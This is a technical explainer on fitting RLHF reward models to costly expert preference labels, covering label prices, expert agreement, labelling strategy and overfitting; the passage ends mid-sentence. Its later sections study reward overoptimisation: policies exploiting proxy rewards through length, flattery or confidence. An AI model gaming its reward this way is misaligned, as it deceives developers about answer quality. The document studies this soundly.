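# Training reward models from scarce and expensive expert preference labels

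## How a reward model is fitted to preference labels, and what expert labels cost

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that people like better. Developers of AI chatbots use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people cannot judge every answer that a language model produces during training. The developers ask people to judge a limited number of answers, fit the reward model to those judgements, and then use its scores in place of human judgements to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

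Almost anyone can judge which of two answers to an everyday prompt is better. When the question is about drug interactions, a contract clause or the design of an experiment, a lay reader can tell which answer reads better, but often not which one is right. These judgements have to come from physicians, lawyers or researchers, and a sum that would buy a hundred thousand judgements from ordinary annotators may buy only one or two thousand from these experts. Much of the research on training a usable reward model from so few judgements uses a strong AI model instead of experts, so it matters in every experiment whether the labels came from experts or from a model.

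### From one verdict to a trained model

A patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The language model writes two answers. Answer A advises against ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and suggests asking the prescriber about paracetamol. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and approves a low dose with food. A pharmacist reads both and picks A. The prompt and its two answers form a comparison, and the pharmacist's choice is an expert label. The same choice would be a crowd label if it came from a lay user or a non-specialist annotator, and an AI label if it came from a language model.

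Developers ask the pharmacist to choose between two answers instead of writing one because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. But a choice conveys little information. Some annotation forms offer an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to A or B before training. The label then carries at most one bit of what the pharmacist knows, even if they spent ten minutes on the question and know exactly what is wrong with answer B.

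The usual reward model is itself a language model with its final output layer removed and a small scoring layer put in its place. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the simplest version: the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model), and the scoring layer takes a weighted sum. To connect scores with verdicts, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

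P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

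loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the untrained reward model scores answer A at 0.4 and the longer, more polished answer B at 1.1, the difference is −0.7. The model therefore assigns the pharmacist's verdict a probability of σ(−0.7) = 0.33, and the loss is −log 0.33, or about 1.10, using the natural logarithm. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise A's score and lower B's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the predicted probability, here 0.67, so a badly misjudged pair has a larger effect than one the model already ranks correctly. If the scores later reach 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, the probability is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. If A led by 2, the loss would be 0.13, and if it led by 5, the loss would be 0.007. The loss never reaches zero, so further training can keep widening the gap on this one pair.

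The Bradley–Terry model has an older use in ranking sports teams, where the conditions are much more favourable than in reward modelling. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a typical answer takes part in only one, which gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, while the known lower bound for estimating N separate scores grows as N log N. The reward model therefore has to score each answer using features it shares with other answers. How much a pharmacist's verdict on one answer helps the model score answers to the next drug question depends on whether the network's features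 pick out "warns of a dangerous interaction" or merely "is shorter".

The pharmacist's work ends once the reward model is trained. Developers then train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores these answers, almost none of which an expert has seen. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

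### How far the policy moves

An unrestrained policy will drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard remedy, in the account of Liu and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point, so that training maximises

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures that distance. For a given prompt, it is the average, over answers the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy. If the starting policy chooses between two answers with equal probability and the trained one picks the first nine times in ten, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. The constant τ sets the penalty for each unit of distance, and doubling every reward has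 the same effect on the trade-off as halving τ.

A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N, the language model generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the scores matters here, which is part of Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model needs to rank answers correctly but doesn't need accurate Bradley–Terry probabilities.

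Best-of-N moves the output away from the starting policy too, by an amount that follows from N alone. Give each possible answer a number u between 0 and 1, for the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. For a single random answer u is uniform. For the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1), and this density is also the factor by which selection has made such an answer more probable. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log N + (N−1) log u. Under the same density log u averages −1/N, and so, leaving aside ties,

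KL = log N − (N−1)/N

Four draws give a KL divergence of 0.64, sixteen give 1.84, and a thousand give only 5.9. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so best-of-N is a gentle form of optimisation. It is also convenient for experiments, because the experimenter can calculate the divergence from N without measuring it.

Overfitting and overoptimisation are different problems that are easy to confuse. Overfitting happens while the reward model is learning. Its fit to the labelled comparisons keeps improving, but its judgement of new ones stays the same or gets worse. Testing it on comparisons held back from training will reveal this. Overoptimisation happens afterwards, when the policy trains against the finished reward model or when N grows in best-of-N. The trained reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the score from the judge it imitates is the gold reward.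 Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward begins to fall. It can happen even when the reward model shows no overfitting on held-back comparisons, because the policy moves towards answers unlike any in those comparisons.

### What a label costs

The best-documented price for ordinary annotation comes from the company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months. The price is probably on the low side because some annotators were unpaid co-authors, and all of them could use search engines and leading language models, which also checked many of the factual pairs in advance.

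These annotators were not specialists, and the Skywork team found some pairs that were hard to judge without domain knowledge. The team concluded that language models with tools were the only practical judges for those pairs, unless it paid for expensive expert annotation.

The closest thing to a measured cost for professional judges comes from *GDPval*, an OpenAI evaluation by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues. People from 44 occupations compared pieces of work from their own field, some by AI models and some by human professionals. A comparison took over an hour on average. When a grader first saw a given task, the monitoring software logged a mean of 109 minutes, worth $86 at the median US wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that median wages probably understate the market price of graders as experienced as theirs. The full design had three outputs per task from each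 AI model and three graders per output. Over 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons for each AI model, which would take at least about 2,000 hours of professional time.

Those hours went into spreadsheets, slide decks and other files that would take a professional about seven hours to produce, often with reference documents to read first. A pharmacist comparing two short answers about ibuprofen would need far less than 109 minutes. But five minutes, the most a Skywork annotator spent, seems short for a specialist who has to check a dose or a legal precedent.

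Hourly pay is easier to find, because the firms that recruit specialists for AI laboratories advertise it. Mercor, one of the largest, offers dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor's listings offer $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average across all Mercor's experts is $111, compared with an industry average of $31 for AI trainers. Narrow specialisms can pay more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics.

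These figures are offers to workers, and Dagens PS notes that many people in this trade get less than the advertised pay. A laboratory also pays the recruiting firm's margin. The work is broader than judging comparisons, and much of it is writing problems the model can't solve and then correcting its answers. For an hour of specialist judgement, $100 to $250 seems a fair rough estimate in medicine, and the range for law is wider at both ends.

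### One budget, worked through

The Skywork paper includes a sample budget of $50,000, which buys 100,000 human labels at an assumed $0.50 a pair. If specialists charge $150 an hour and take 15 minutes per judgement, each label costs $37.50, and the same budget buys 1,333 labels, or 333 hours of work. The 15 minutes is an assumption, set between Skywork's five-minute ceiling and the 109 minutes in GDPval.

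| Judge | Pay | Time per judgement | Cost per label | Labels for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotator | by the pair | seconds to minutes | $0.50 | 100,000 |
| Lawyer, lowest listed rate | $60 an hour | 5 minutes (assumed) | $5.00 | 10,000 |
| Specialist in the example | $150 an hour | 15 minutes (assumed) | $37.50 | 1,333 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 an hour | 15 minutes (assumed) | $100.00 | 500 |
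| GDPval grader | median wage | 109 minutes | $86.00 | 581 |

The specialist's label costs 75 times as much as the annotator's, mostly because it takes longer. At the industry average of $31 an hour, fifty cents pays for about one minute of an annotator's time. The specialist earns five times as much per hour and takes fifteen times as long. Halving the reading time, say by shortening the answers, would save as much as halving the pay.

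The label budget, meaning all the money or expert hours available for judgements, has to cover testing as well as training. If the team holds back 267 of the 1,333 labels, or a fifth, for testing, 1,066 are left for training. With 267 test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Teams that buy labels in bulk from a vendor also waste some of them. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects teams to throw out a larger share of the early batches while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. At $37.50 a label, $500,000 buys about 13,300 labels before any are thrown out. Labels are also hard to stockpile because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so they lose some of their value as the model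 changes.

Public preference datasets are much larger. The Skywork collection holds 40 million pairs, 26 million of which remained after curation, and language models and reward models did nearly all of the curating. Preference 700K pools about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. One release of Chatbot Arena votes has about 100,000 crowd labels. The specialist budget buys little more than one label for every 100 in the Chatbot Arena release, and about one for every 20,000 of Skywork's curated pairs.

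Raw counts overstate the value of the big datasets. When Liu and colleagues at Skywork added 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting data, the reward model hardly improved, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. But 290,000 is still more than 200 times the 1,333 labels that the $50,000 buys from specialists, and at $37.50 each, that many would cost almost $11 million. The budget also covers 1,333 comparisons only if one specialist judges each. If three have to judge every pair because specialists disagree, it covers 444.

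## How far experts agree, and how many should judge each comparison

Paying three specialists to judge every pair makes sense only if outvoting a mistaken specialist improves the reward model more than spending the same budget on additional pairs would. That depends on how often and why specialists disagree.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge medical comparisons this way in *ClinAlign*. They began with 103,575 prompts with paired answers from public preference datasets, where most of the labels came from ordinary users. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical prompts, and three physicians independently relabeled each pair. In all, 111 physicians from a wide range of specialties took part.

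All three physicians chose the same answer in 55.2% of the comparisons and split two to one in the rest. Two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time on average, because one of the three possible pairs still agrees in a two-to-one split. The physicians matched the original users' choices less often, in 60 to 64% of cases. Random choices would match half the time, so physicians agreed with each other about 20 points more often than chance and with users 10 to 14 points more often.

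### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked the answers of five language models for correctness, and pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average. But for two of the models, only 13.6% and 16.6% of answers were correct. Two graders who each accepted 14% of answers at random would agree on 76% of them.

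Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The German physicians' mean kappa was 0.612. In a preference comparison, each answer wins about half the time if the form shuffles their order, so chance agreement is 50% and a raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40. Lyu and colleagues report slightly higher values, 0.42 to 0.51 for pairs of physicians and 0.47 for all three together. Those values are too high for 55.2% unanimity if the physicians had only two options. A "tie" option on the form would explain the difference, because a third option lowers chance agreement.

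Agreement falls in a similar range in other professional work. Two clinicians who independently judged 50 AI responses in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.47. A panel of experts assessing machine-written surveys of research literature in *DeepSurvey* (2026) reached 0.66. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave marks out of ten to the same 15 essay answers. One examiner agreed poorly with the other two (kappas of 0.38 and 0.29). These two kappas count near misses as partial agreement, and 15 answers is a very small sample.

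### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are slips, where an expert misreads a dose or clicks the wrong button and would give a different verdict on a second look. The only direct way to measure slips is to show the same expert the same case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

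Haste probably adds to the slips. Lyu and colleagues put their physicians' total work at 632 hours, apparently including later work on written scoring criteria. The physicians therefore spent at most 108 seconds, on average, on each of the 21,102 verdicts, including the time to read a prompt and two answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for other causes in HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built for testing chatbots. In this dataset, 186 physicians judged whether AI answers met each written criterion, and those grading the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time. Very little of this came from differences in how strict the physicians were. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, including any slips. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced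 disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer can't expect to solve the problem by dismissing a few bad judges.

Some of the disagreement comes from close calls. The HealthBench physicians nearly always agreed on clearly good answers and split over middling ones. This is partly true by definition, since an answer gets a middling pass rate when physicians split over it, but the pattern was still present, though weaker, when Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdict they were trying to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a split over a close call correctly indicates a small gap in reward, so neither side has made a mistake.

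Missing information had a clearer effect. If the patient with the sore back had asked about ibuprofen without mentioning warfarin, one pharmacist might have preferred a direct answer and another an answer that first asked about other medicines. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the prompt was vague or left out something that a follow-up question could have settled. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Rewriting vague prompts before paying experts to judge the answers should therefore remove some disagreement, but not much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

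Experts may also hold different professional standards. The Thai examiners disagreed mostly about three answers to a single question. Without those answers, agreement among all three rose to 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They seem to have disagreed about how to mark that question, rather than marking carelessly throughout.

A common way to model unequal judges, described by Liu and colleagues, is to give each one a reliability β and multiply the reward gap by it:

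P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

A judge with a high β nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and a judge with β near zero picks at random. This approach works for mistakes, but it assumes that everyone would rank the answers the same way if they made none. It doesn't work for two lawyers who rank the answers in opposite orders for good reasons. Developers then have to decide whose standard the reward model should learn, a choice that Liu and colleagues count among the central statistical problems of RLHF.

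### When "which is better?" is the wrong question

Experts may agree well on one quality of an answer and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters assessed chatbots' emotional-support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view, although the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). A single overall preference combines all such qualities, and developers can't see how much weight each received.

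Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined what this means for safety. They used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose the better of two answers to a clinical prompt without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also rate answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, and a −1 or −2 marks a clinically meaningful failure. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models.

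Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B most, but it failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last, failed in 6.8%. The ranking is weak evidence about the models because they didn't all answer the same questions. For example, models that can read images had to interpret electrocardiograms, and clinicians recorded a failure in 89.9% of those answers.

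The individual votes are better evidence, because the same clinician chose between the two answers and rated both. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 comparisons:

| Clinician's own ratings | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer rated worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Both answers rated equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Chosen answer rated better | 54.0% | 61.0% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

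In the vote-level figures from Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians seldom voted for an answer they considered more dangerous. When a clinician's harmlessness ratings differed between the two answers, the clinician chose the safer one 93% of the time. When the accuracy ratings differed, the clinician chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, since clinicians may rate an answer more kindly when they have also chosen it. Even so, they support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

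The ties are a bigger problem for training. If both answers are equally safe, the clinician has to choose on other grounds, and the standard loss treats that label the same as one given because an answer contained a dangerous error. About four labels in ten therefore carry no information about harm, and the reward model learns whatever else distinguished the two answers.

The clinicians' votes often reflected length or presentation, and the answers they preferred were systematically longer. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from different sets of features, measuring the fit by a pseudo-R² that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy ratings gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek urgent care gave a value close to zero, so the clinicians were not simply marking down caution.

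On this basis, Elhassan and colleagues say that surface features slightly outweigh safety. That reading is doubtful because all the features together gave only 0.731, so the two sets overlap heavily, and because completeness isn't just a surface feature in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign is incomplete. Still, more votes on the same question would reproduce the same mixture of reasons. Their remedy is to reverse a vote whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. That affects at most about 6% of votes and leaves ties unchanged. If the labelling form had separate questions about harm and accuracy, developers could at least see which labels are ties.

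### One judge or three

Suppose the developers can afford 3,000 expert judgements, and each expert is right 80% of the time, where "right" means choosing the answer that most such experts would choose. The developers can have 3,000 comparisons labelled once each, or have 1,000 labelled three times each and take the majority vote. With three labels, all three experts are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

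To compare the two plans, count a verdict for the better answer as +1 and a verdict for the worse one as −1. An expert who is right with probability p then contributes 2p − 1 on average, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is never wrong. Random errors average out only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many labels. If errors are random and independent, each label is therefore worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect one:

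- 3,000 single labels: 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080 units of information
- 1,000 majority votes: 1,000 × 0.792² = 627 units

Collecting one label per comparison is clearly better. Dorner and Hardt (*Don't Label Twice*, 2024) show that the same inequality holds for any p above one half. Taking a majority of three labels multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1.5. That factor would have to exceed √3, about 1.73, to make up for having a third as many comparisons.

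Developers can estimate this weight without knowing the right answers. If two experts are each right with probability p, make independent errors, and each answer wins half the time, their kappa is (2p − 1)². Under these assumptions, the 70% agreement in ClinAlign gives a kappa of 0.40 and implies that physicians are right about 82% of the time, close to the 80% in the example.

| Each expert right | Two experts agree | Kappa, or value of one label | 3,000 single labels | 1,000 majority votes |
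|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 120 | 88 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 480 | 323 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 1,080 | 627 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 1,920 | 891 |

The rule is most accurate for close comparisons. When an expert who made no mistakes would choose A 90% of the time, the advantage of single labels at p = 80% drops from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3.

Two changes would narrow the gap but not close it. The developers could ask a third expert only when the first two disagree. This takes an average of 2.32 judgements per comparison, so 3,000 judgements would yield 1,293 majority verdicts worth 811 units. If three experts judge every comparison, the developers could also record how the vote split. With these experts, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time, while a two-to-one verdict is right only 80% of the time, the same as one expert alone. Weighting the verdicts accordingly raises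 their total value from 627 units to about 660.

Training experiments give mixed results on whether to label each example more than once. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study of decision trees in which repeated labels worked better when labels were very noisy. They also cite a 2021 study of fine-tuned language models, a setting closer to reward modelling, in which single labels worked better at realistic noise levels.

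Collecting three votes per comparison makes more sense when the comparisons themselves are expensive to prepare. Someone may have to write a realistic case, remove a patient's identifying details or prepare reference documents before any expert can judge the answers. At 80% accuracy, three votes become better value once preparing a comparison costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a single judgement, or about $64 if each judgement costs $37.50.

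A team with few comparisons and many judgements to allocate doesn't have to spread the extra votes evenly. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) presents a method that picks the next item to label by how much the label might improve the final verdicts. On both simulated and real data, it gave more accurate verdicts than earlier methods for the same money. More votes add little where the first few agree. Chen and colleagues also advise setting the most ambiguous items aside when money is short, since those can take many votes without producing a clear result. Their labels came from crowd workers, and they aimed to get each label right, which is not quite the same as training a good reward model.

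Extra votes are less useful when experts make the same errors. If all the experts are wrong about the same 20% of comparisons, a majority of three is still right only 80% of the time, and 1,000 majority votes are worth 360 units instead of the 627 they would be worth if errors were independent. Collecting more single labels won't correct a shared error either. If experts consistently favour long answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too, so the developers would do better to change the question or the panel.

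The ClinAlign figures aren't enough to tell how far this applies. Physicians would be expected to agree unanimously on 55% of pairs if each had an 82% chance of being right on every pair. The same rate would be expected if they always agreed on 40% of pairs and chose at random on the other 60%. In the second case, a second and third vote add almost nothing, because physicians have no majority view on the pairs where they choose at random.

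### Judging the test comparisons

Labs often collect more labels per comparison for test sets than for training sets. Whether this makes sense depends on what the test is for. If the goal is to find out which of two reward models is better, collecting one label on each of more comparisons again works better, and Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers this case. Random label errors shrink the gap between the two models' measured accuracies but don't reverse it, and the larger number of comparisons more than makes up for the smaller gap. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same with human raters. Rankings were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on half as many.

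An exception occurs when one reward model has learned the experts' mistakes. For example, if the experts favor long answers, a model that also favors them will look better than it is. Majority votes can restore the correct ranking of the models if the experts are right more often than not on the affected pairs, though this may take many more than three votes per pair.

Repeated judgements are more useful when developers want to know how accurate a reward model is. If experts are right 80% of the time, a perfect reward model would agree with them only 80% of the time. A model that agreed with them on 70% of test comparisons would be right on about 83%, assuming its errors were independent of theirs. Developers can make this correction only if they know how accurate the experts are. Measured agreement also depends on which expert judgements are used as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*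 (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, describes an AI judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Developers may also want to know how opinion divides, not only what the majority prefers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used human ratings from seven datasets to simulate larger pools of raters. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item sometimes made comparisons between models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that more ratings per item helped when the measure accounted for the spread of judgements.

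Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several verdicts on each comparison in a small sample, to see whether the judges understand the task the same way, and then one verdict on each remaining comparison. At $37.50 each, second verdicts on 100 comparisons cost $3,750 and measure agreement between experts to within about nine percentage points.

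## Why a reward model trained on few labels overfits and is overoptimised sooner

The $50,000 budget leaves 1,066 specialist labels for training, each on a different comparison. Even if all the labels were correct, they would not determine which scoring rule the reward model learns, because a very large number of rules fit them. Many of these rules have little to do with medicine or law. Some rely on length or style, and a policy trained to maximise such a rule's score will learn to produce answers that the rule scores too highly.

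### Many rules fit the same verdicts

The scoring layer alone has 4,096 weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and each verdict puts only one condition on them. Unless some comparisons nearly duplicate others, some set of weights gives every chosen answer a lead of exactly 1, and the weights can still vary in 3,030 independent directions without changing any of those leads. This would be true even if the verdicts had been decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence that the reward model has learned anything. A perfect fit stops being guaranteed only with more than 4,096 labels, which would cost about $154,000 at $37.50 each. Developers usually adjust the rest of the network as well, which adds billions of weights.

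Chance correlations are also large in a set this small. Over 1,066 labels, a feature unrelated to quality would match the specialists' preferences half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. But a network has thousands of features. Among 4,096 independent features unrelated to quality, the highest match rate would be about 56%, and that feature could not be distinguished from a weak but real signal using the training labels. With 100,000 labels, the highest match rate would be less than 51%.

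Gradient descent tends to settle first on simple rules that explain many verdicts, and the best-studied example is favouring the longer answer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) followed individual comparisons from general-purpose preference data over several training passes and recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the other. The longer answer was usually the preferred one in the pairs the model ranked correctly by the widest margins, and the model nearly always scored the longer answer higher in the pairs it ranked wrongly by the widest margins. The length bias remained even after the researchers balanced the data for length.

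More labels would get rid of the lucky features, but not of features that go along with the experts' choices without being the reason for them. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved this for direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy straight to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into a core part, such as drug safety, and a spurious part, such as length. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Selective Tie Learning*, length can then predict verdicts in two ways. Chosen answers may be longer on average, or a bigger advantage in safety may tend to come with a bigger advantage in length, so that length picks up some of safety's predictive power. Both depend only on where the comparisons come from, so a larger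 sample from the same source contains the same pattern. The proof covers simplified policies that weigh fixed features, and it involves no judges.

Expert labels can have this problem too, since the clinicians on the MOOVE platform systematically preferred longer answers. Correcting for length alone may not be enough. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several such features at once, and once length is corrected for, optimisation is most likely to exploit flattery and expressed confidence instead. The paper also cites an experiment in which balancing the data for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

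### How optimisation finds the errors

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences for InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always in favour of the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, with best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

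One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which has a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With a hundred draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The wider search had turned up an answer that the proxy badly overrated. With 30,000 draws, it picked a description of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a pothole above the correct answer, which shows that the gold model's scores can also be wrong. Results for single questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

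Part of the loss is ordinary selection on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. Training on fewer labels makes the errors larger and the fraction smaller. But under this formula the gold reward always keeps rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly, so it can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

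Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. Suppose the pharmacist's comparisons contain answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they include the warning about bleeding. A reward model that gives points for length ranks these answers well. A policy trained against it can then write 900-word answers, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments. A small training set should make the problem worse because it covers a narrower range of answers, so the policy moves outside that range sooner.

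### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold reward well. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The gain R is zero at the start. The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it later predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

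In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so a reward model is overoptimised sooner when α/(2β) is smaller. For example, using invented constants, a better reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.25 peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4, or best-of-147) with a gain of 1. A worse one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 peaks at d = 1 (about best-of-6) with a gain of 0.4, and by best-of-147 its gain has fallen to zero. A team using the worse model would therefore get no improvement if it copied the number of draws from a project with the better one.

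In reinforcement learning the peak comes at log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide for the other. The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

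In these experiments, Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting point, which has the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at any given distance without measurably raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert disagrees in *Over Optimization*, a later chapter of his textbook, where he writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance, but he gives no measurement. If Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty can only help a team with few labels to stop in time, and the team still has to know when to stop, whether it relies on an ensemble of reward models or on a stopping rule.

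More training data raised the gold reward and weakened overoptimisation, but α and β followed no simple trend as the amount of data changed. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-back comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss through larger size and the other through more labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also measured results with a gold reward model, but studied training in several rounds with new comparisons in each. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than keeping only the newest or taking a sample. With the reward model from the first round alone, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200.

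### The 2,000-comparison threshold and repeated passes

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. The $50,000 specialist budget would buy fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

An obvious objection is that a reward model with so little data gets too few training updates, and that going over the same comparisons several times would fix this. Gao and colleagues tested it:

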